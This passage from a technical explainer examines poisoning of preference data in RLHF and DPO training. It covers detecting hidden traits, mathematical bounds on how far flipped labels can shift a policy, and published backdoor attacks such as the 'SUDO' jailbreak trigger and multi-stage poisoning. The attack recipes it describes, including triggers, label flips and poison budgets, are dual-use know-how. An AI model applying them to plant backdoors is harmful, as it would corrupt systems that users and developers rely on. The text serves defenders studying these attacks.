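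SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists written by a model with a favorite animal. An earlier method that also converts soft prompts into text identified it in 17, while the methods that searched for text in other ways never did. SALVE also identified the animal in datasets that didn't change the trained model's preference. A positive result is still a reason to investigate in such cases, because the same data might have more effect on another model or with different training settings.

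For preference data, Hu and colleagues used the 25,000-pair selections from Tulu 2.5 and replaced the ordinary training loss with the DPO loss. They ran SALVE three times with each of the five models. One language model then read each recovered prompt and predicted five ways the training might change behavior. A second model checked whether any prediction matched the trait.

For almost every model, at least one of the three runs produced a prompt that clearly revealed the trait. One prompt recovered from the misalignment data described a "malevolent AI" whose purpose was to make others suffer. On random samples of Tulu 2.5, SALVE almost always returned generic prompts, so false alarms were rare.

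Some runs failed, and even useful prompts contained invented details. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data included a promise to give only compliments, followed by an unrelated remark about carbohydrates. Prompts recovered with Qwen2.5 switched into Chinese partway through. A single prompt may also capture only the strongest effect in a dataset. An attacker might exploit this by selecting comparisons that also teach something harmless and more obvious, such as a preference for short answers. Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to have hidden effects, so it isn't clear how well SALVE would have explained the accidental sycophancy in OLMo 3.

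A developer worried about a particular trait can test for it more directly by writing a system prompt for that trait and calculating the attacker's score. In the owl example, 500 of the selected comparisons would have an average component of about 0.088, while the average for 500 random ones would rarely be more than 0.005 from zero. The developer also needs similar data from a trusted source as a baseline, because good answers may naturally lean toward some traits.

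A developer who finds the bias this way still can't remove it by deleting comparisons. Every comparison in the selected set has an owl component of at least 0.064, so the average of those that remain can't reach zero. The developer would have to add comparisons with a negative owl component or go back to the original dataset.

### Clean examples that strengthen a poison

Ordinary content filters look for harmful or incorrect text, but poisoned preference datasets don't need to contain any. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

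Testing a suspicious batch on its own can also be misleading. In *Homeopathic Learning*'s experiments on German answers, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect by themselves. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the user's name was Michael, and never did so for the other names tested. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone didn't have this effect.

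The clean examples help the model separate the trigger from the task. Every poisoned example contains both the name Michael and a request to continue a list of numbers, so training could link the German-speaking teacher's influence to either one. Clean number lists from users with other names rule out the task. The paper models the strength of the backdoor as

1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)),

where P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants c and a represent how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the trigger and to the task. With the paper's illustrative values of 1,500 and 50, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones.

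The clean data's similarity to the poison matters more than its quantity. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to zero. In another experiment, the poison consisted of examples of a model cheating on simple tasks under a system prompt that asked it to. Training on this data alone produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. Mixing one part poison with four parts honest answers to similar tasks raised the rate to 15.7%, while using four common instruction datasets in place of the honest answers gave rates between 6.0% and 9.7%.

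None of these experiments used preference comparisons, but the same confusion between task and trigger could arise there. Until someone studies this, a developer should test a suspect batch both alone and mixed with the other training comparisons.

### A separate budget for selection

K counts the comparisons an attacker could falsify. Someone who only selects which genuine comparisons to include creates no false labels, so a bound based on the number of false labels would wrongly rule out any effect. The developer needs a second budget, R, for the number of comparisons someone could have left out.

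For a linear reward, the earlier reasoning still works when R is small. With λ = 0.1, removing any 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons moves the weights by at most about 0.22, the same as the limit for adding 1,000. But once an attacker can remove about 13% of the data, the limit exceeds the greatest possible distance between any two sets of trained weights at that penalty, so it places no useful restriction on the owl attack, which removes 90%.

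Partition certificates have the same difficulty. Even if the developer splits the data by annotator, the certificate from the earlier 35-to-15 vote covers removals from only nine annotators, while someone who filters the whole file can remove data from all 500.

To set R, the developer needs a signed list of everything the annotators submitted, made before anyone filtered it. Signatures on individual records aren't enough, because the remaining records still have valid signatures after others are removed. If the list has 100,000 entries and the training file has 99,000, then R is 1,000. Without such a list, the developer can't tell whether a supplier who delivers 10,000 comparisons collected exactly that many or chose them from a million.

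For an AI judge, the list should include every response that could have been compared. If the student writes five answers and the judge's scores decide which two to compare, the judge controls the selection as well as the label. The developer can remove the judge's control over the selection by drawing the two answers at random.

The developer's own filters need the same scrutiny. If a quality-scoring model selects the best tenth of the data, whoever trained that model may have been able to control the selection. If the developer only wants a smaller dataset, they can avoid this problem by finalizing the full list first and then sampling from it at random.

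## Checking whether the policy is bounded too

A developer who has bounded how far an attacker can shift the reward still has to work out how far the policy could move. This would take a few lines of algebra if training found the exact optimum, but real training only approximates it. An attacker can also influence the policy through data that isn't used to train the reward model.

### From a reward bound to a probability bound

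Under the KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each response y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here π₀(y) is the probability of response y under the starting model, or reference policy. Z is the sum of π₀ × e^(r/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an attack changes every response's reward by at most δ. The top of the fraction then changes by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). Every term in Z changes by at most the same factor, so Z does too. In the worst case one rises while the other falls, and the probability changes by a factor of at most

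e^(2δ/β).

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* to show that the KL penalty helps hide any one person's data. The argument uses only the size of the reward change, so it also works for poisoning.

For the linear reward with λ = 0.1, flipping 1,000 of the 100,000 labels moves the weights by at most 0.2. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so δ is also 0.2. The factor is then about 1.5 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 0.1.

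The same factor limits the odds of any group of responses, such as all those that recommend the unproven medical treatment. A limit on a group is more useful than a limit on one response, because any particular long text is very improbable anyway. The table shows how common a behavior could become after the attack if the clean policy showed it 1% or 0.01% of the time.

| β | Largest change in odds | From 1% to at most | From 0.01% to at most |
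|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.3 | 3.8 times | 3.7% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 55 times | 36% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 times | 97% | 23% |

These limits hold for every prompt, including prompts with a trigger that nobody has thought to test. A developer can also use them to calculate how many flips are tolerable. For example, if β is 0.1 and a behavior with a probability of 0.01% must stay below 1%, its odds can rise by a factor of at most 101. That allows up to 1,153 flips, enough to cover five malicious annotators but not six.

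Raising β makes the policy harder to steer, but it also weakens the effect of honest preferences. An honest margin of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and by only 2.7 when β is 1. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplied every reward by ten, a β of 1 would allow as much steering as 0.1 did before.

A certificate that only guarantees which response gets the higher reward doesn't bound the policy in this way. The reward margin could still fall from 1 to 0.01, which would cut the odds of the higher-reward response against the other by a factor of about 20,000 when β is 0.1.

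### Picking the best of n responses

When a developer uses best-of-n selection on a fixed set of candidates, an attack can't change the winner if the winner's lead over the runner-up is more than 2δ, or 0.4 in the running example. If the lead is smaller, an attack might change the winner, but the replacement's clean score would be at most 0.4 lower.

The gap between the two highest scores tends to shrink as the number of candidates grows. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the gap exceeds 0.4 about 64% of the time with four candidates and 41% with 32.

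Best-of-n also has a limit that doesn't depend on the reward. It can only choose from responses the model generated, so it can't make any behavior more than n times as common, even if the attacker controls the reward model completely. With 32 candidates, a behavior that the model shows 0.1% of the time can appear in at most about 3% of the selected responses. But if the developer trains the model on the selected responses and repeats the process, the limit applies separately to each round, so the increase could compound to as much as 32,768 times over three rounds.

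The three-round experiments by Baumgärtner and colleagues are consistent with this. Every attack succeeded when the model already mentioned the target in the way the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its responses before best-of-n training. At that rate, a set of 32 candidates contains at least one such response about 82% of the time. They infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean model already mentions this often. They didn't test that case, because their attacks also poisoned the fine-tuning data.

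They tried using a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned model's responses. The reward model seldom picked responses that mentioned the target unless most of the candidates did. They therefore recommend getting the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data from different sources.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the candidates at random but favors higher scores. It shows how one parameter moves this version between the reference policy and ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed set of candidates, small reward changes shift the softer version's selection probabilities gradually, much as they do in the KL-penalized optimum, instead of suddenly changing the winner.

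### Why training may miss the optimum

Developers can't calculate the best policy directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Many instead use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the policy in small steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate way to optimize the KL-penalized objective.

The bound doesn't necessarily apply to a policy that only comes close to the best objective value. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that any policy's shortfall on this objective equals β times its KL divergence from the best policy. If β is 0.1 and training falls short by 0.05, the divergence is 0.5, so a behavior that the best policy shows in 0.01% of responses could appear in almost 9%. A developer can't easily measure the shortfall, since the best possible value also depends on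 Z.

Zhang points out other reasons why training can miss its target. PPO limits the size of its updates by clipping them, which introduces bias. In large systems, the responses may come from an older copy of the policy than the one being trained. A neural network may also be unable to represent the best policy.

In their privacy paper, Zhang and colleagues extend the bound to inexact training. Suppose training gets every response's probability to within a factor of c of its value under the best policy, with both the clean data and the poisoned data. The overall factor is then at most

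c² × e^(2δ/β).

If c is 2 and β is 1, the limit rises from 1.5 to about 6. But c has to hold for every response, including those never sampled during training, so no ordinary test can establish that it does.

They also note that the original bound covers only one sampled response. For a conversation with five replies, each drawn separately from the policy, the limit is raised to the fifth power. With β at 1, a given series of replies could become up to about 7.4 times as likely.

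### Fooling the reward model but not the policy

Imperfect training can also protect the policy. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an annotator who tries to make the model help with any harmful request that contains the trigger word "SUDO". The annotator adds the word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as better.

One experiment poisoned a public dataset about harmlessness and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) was enough to corrupt the reward model. The smaller model's accuracy at picking the safer response fell from 73.3% to 42.5% on triggered prompts but didn't fall on clean ones.

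Changing the policy took ten times as much poisoned data as changing the reward model. After PPO, the backdoor appeared at both model sizes only when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned.

One reason may be that accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, while the policy also depends on the size of the margin. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states that the best policy's log-odds equal the reference policy's plus the margin divided by β. If the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to refuse a request as to comply, and β is 0.1, the reward for complying has to be 0.69 higher than the reward for refusing before the best policy does both equally often. With a margin of only 0.1, the reward model would still get the comparison wrong, but what users see would hardly change.

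Rando and Tramèr found that more poison produced larger margins in favor of harmful responses. More poison also put more triggered prompts into PPO, because they reused the same prompts for reward model training and PPO. The 5% figure therefore reflects both effects. It also isn't a fixed threshold, since poisoning 3% was enough when PPO made two passes over the data, although the backdoor was weaker. Poisoning 3% was also enough when the attack covered only prompts about murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other topics.

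They mention in a footnote that they had also poisoned the data used for the earlier fine-tuning. They did this for simplicity and say that the attack works without it. Later experiments by Sanderson and colleagues suggest that poisoning this data can matter a great deal.

### Poisoning several stages

Sanderson and colleagues tested three pipelines, all of which begin by fine-tuning a model on example answers. The first continues with DPO, the second trains a reward model and uses it for PPO, and the third uses DPO and then PPO. They ran these on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

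The attacker adds a trigger phrase to harmful requests in the fine-tuning data and replaces the refusals with harmful answers. They also add the same phrase to prompts in the comparisons and flip the labels. The researchers measured how often the finished model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

The percentages for the two kinds of data aren't comparable because they are based on different totals. The fine-tuning percentage is based only on the 4,500 examples of refusals, so 0.5% is about 23 examples. For the preference data, 0.5% of the roughly 42,500 comparisons is about 213. The table therefore includes approximate numbers of poisoned records.

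| Later training | Fine-tuning data poisoned | Comparisons poisoned | Total records | Compliance with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | None | 90 | Over 90% |
| DPO | 4% | None | 180 | 0% |
| DPO | None | 1.5% | 638 | 92.8% |
| DPO | 0.5% | 1% | 448 | 100% |
| DPO | 2% | 0.5% | 303 | 60.8% |
| PPO | 2% | None | 90 | Near zero |
| PPO | None | 5% | 2,127 | Near zero |
| PPO | 2% | 5% | 2,217 | Much higher, except in the smallest model |

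Running DPO or PPO on clean data seemed to remove the backdoor from a model fine-tuned on poisoned data. But the backdoor survived if the attacker had also poisoned the DPO or PPO stage. With PPO, poisoning either stage alone had little effect.

With DPO, splitting a nominal budget of 1.5% between the two stages worked better than using it all on comparisons. The split attack also used about 190 fewer records, so its advantage is larger than it looks from the percentages. The paper describes the attack with 2% and 0.5% as having a greater total budget than the split that reached 100%. But that attack changed fewer records than the split did, which may help explain why it did worse.

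PPO probably needs both kinds of poison because it can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. Suppose a clean fine-tuned model complies with one in 10,000 triggered requests. One pass over 2,127 triggered prompts, with one response to each, would produce about 0.2 harmful responses for the poisoned reward model to score highly. If poisoned fine-tuning had raised compliance to 90%, there would be about 1,900. Sanderson and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly. Even if it's correct, reward poisoning alone can still do harm, since Wu and colleagues got a policy to give one chosen response by flipping 1% of the labels.

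The smallest Qwen3 model resisted the combined PPO attack even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. But in Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals was enough to make triggered responses clearly more harmful when 5% of the comparisons were also poisoned.

In the third pipeline, a clean DPO stage between fine-tuning and PPO largely removed the backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and PPO with the poisoned reward model didn't restore it. But a backdoor planted during DPO survived PPO with a poisoned reward model. An extra training stage may therefore help if its data is trusted, but otherwise it gives the attacker another chance to plant a backdoor.

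They also tested two attackers who don't coordinate and so use different triggers. With DPO, the trigger in the comparisons had a large effect and the one in the fine-tuning data had a small one. With PPO, neither had much effect. The PPO test used less poison than the main experiments, 1% of the refusals and 3% of the comparisons, so it doesn't prove that attackers need a shared trigger.

### Is DPO easier to poison than a reward model?

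In the simplest case, the reward is linear, the policy is log-linear with the same features, and optimization is exact. DPO and reward learning then produce the same policy from the same comparisons, poisoned or clean, provided their weight penalties match. With β at 0.1, DPO's weights move ten times as far from the starting policy's weights as the reward's weights move from zero. The penalty is proportional to the square of that distance, so a DPO penalty coefficient of 0.001 matches a reward penalty coefficient of 0.1. Any difference in vulnerability has to come from the ways real training departs from this case, or from differences between the attacks.

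The published results on backdoors vary a lot.

| Study | Training | Choice of comparisons | Passes over the data | Poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Random | 1 | 5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | Random | 2 | 3%, with a weaker effect |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Random | Up to 5 | 4–5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Selected using a clean model | 5 | 0.5% |
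| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | Random | 1 | 1.5–2% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | PPO | Random | 1 | More than 5% |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is much easier to poison than PPO, because poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough for DPO, while Rando and Tramèr had needed at least 4% for PPO. But Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't run PPO themselves. Their 0.5% attack also benefited from a clean trained model that helped select the comparisons and from five passes over the data. After two passes, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers at 2.09 out of 5, barely above the 1.99 for random selection. When they chose comparisons at random, DPO needed about as much poisoned data as PPO had.

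They made the attack on DPO much more effective by selecting comparisons with a method similar to Rando and Tramèr's, which used the size of the reward gap and hadn't helped against PPO. They suspect that learning in two steps makes PPO less sensitive to carefully chosen poison. They also found that DPO became more vulnerable as β fell, as the formula for the best policy would predict.

Sanderson and colleagues offer the fairest comparison, because they used the same preference pairs and trigger for DPO and PPO. DPO was clearly more vulnerable when the fine-tuning data was clean. But β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, so at the optimum a given reward margin would have shifted PPO's log-odds only a third as much as DPO's. DPO also updated the whole model, while PPO trained only a small set of added weights. These differences may account for some of the gap.

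Theory can give the opposite ranking. Nika and colleagues argue that distant targets make DPO relatively harder to attack. They assume that training reaches the optimum, so a poisoned reward can pull the policy toward responses it almost never gives. In practice, PPO may never sample those responses.

Developers should therefore compare the methods under the attack they expect. If outsiders can influence only the comparisons and the harmful behavior is rare in the starting model, PPO may offer some protection. Much of that protection could disappear if outsiders can also influence the fine-tuning data.

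### What a claim about the whole pipeline needs

A claim about the finished policy needs a separate attack budget for each training stage, stated as both a number of records and a percentage. The budgets should cover fine-tuning examples, preference comparisons and the prompts used in reinforcement learning, since an attacker who controls those prompts can put triggers in them. If a stage scores answers by fixed rules, such as whether a calculation is correct, an attacker has no preference labels to flip in that stage.

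The bound also assumes a trusted reference policy. If poisoning could change each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor of up to F, the limit on the best policy becomes

F² × e^(2δ/β).

With β at 1, an F of 2 would raise the limit from 1.5 to 6. The fine-tuning attack by Sanderson and colleagues raised compliance from near zero to over 90%, so F would be far too large for the limit to be useful. A poisoned starting model can also affect the reward. Rando and Tramèr built the reward model and the policy from the same fine-tuned model, and the linear bound fails if an attacker has influenced the features.

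The reward bound has to cover the responses the policy produces. For a linear reward with limited feature lengths, δ covers every possible text. For other reward models, a developer may have a bound only for certain responses. Zhang and colleagues' privacy paper includes a version of the proof for this case. It adds a small allowance for responses outside the bound, as long as the policy rarely produces them.

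That condition has to hold for the poisoned policy as well as the clean one. Suppose the clean policy gives some response once in a million times, and an attack raises that response's reward by 2 without changing the reward for any other response. With β at 0.1, the best policy would then give that response 99.8% of the time. A developer who checked the reward only on the clean policy's usual outputs would have missed the change.

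Finally, the developer should test the finished policy with triggers, because the models in both backdoor studies behaved safely on ordinary prompts. The tests should plant the same trigger in several stages at once, because the PPO attacks looked harmless when Sanderson and colleagues tried them separately. If a model refuses 250 out of 250 triggered requests, the developer can be 95% confident that it would comply with no more than about 1.2% of similar requests. That result applies only to the trigger and attack the developer tested.

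For the hypothetical dataset, the claim might be that flipping any 1,000 of the 100,000 labels changes the probability of any response to any prompt by a factor of at most 1.5. A complete version would also have to state the assumptions that β is 1, the reward is linear with λ = 0.1 and fixed features, the policy is the exact optimum, and no outsider influenced the reference policy or the features. If an attacker could have changed even 23 fine-tuning examples, the claim would not apply.
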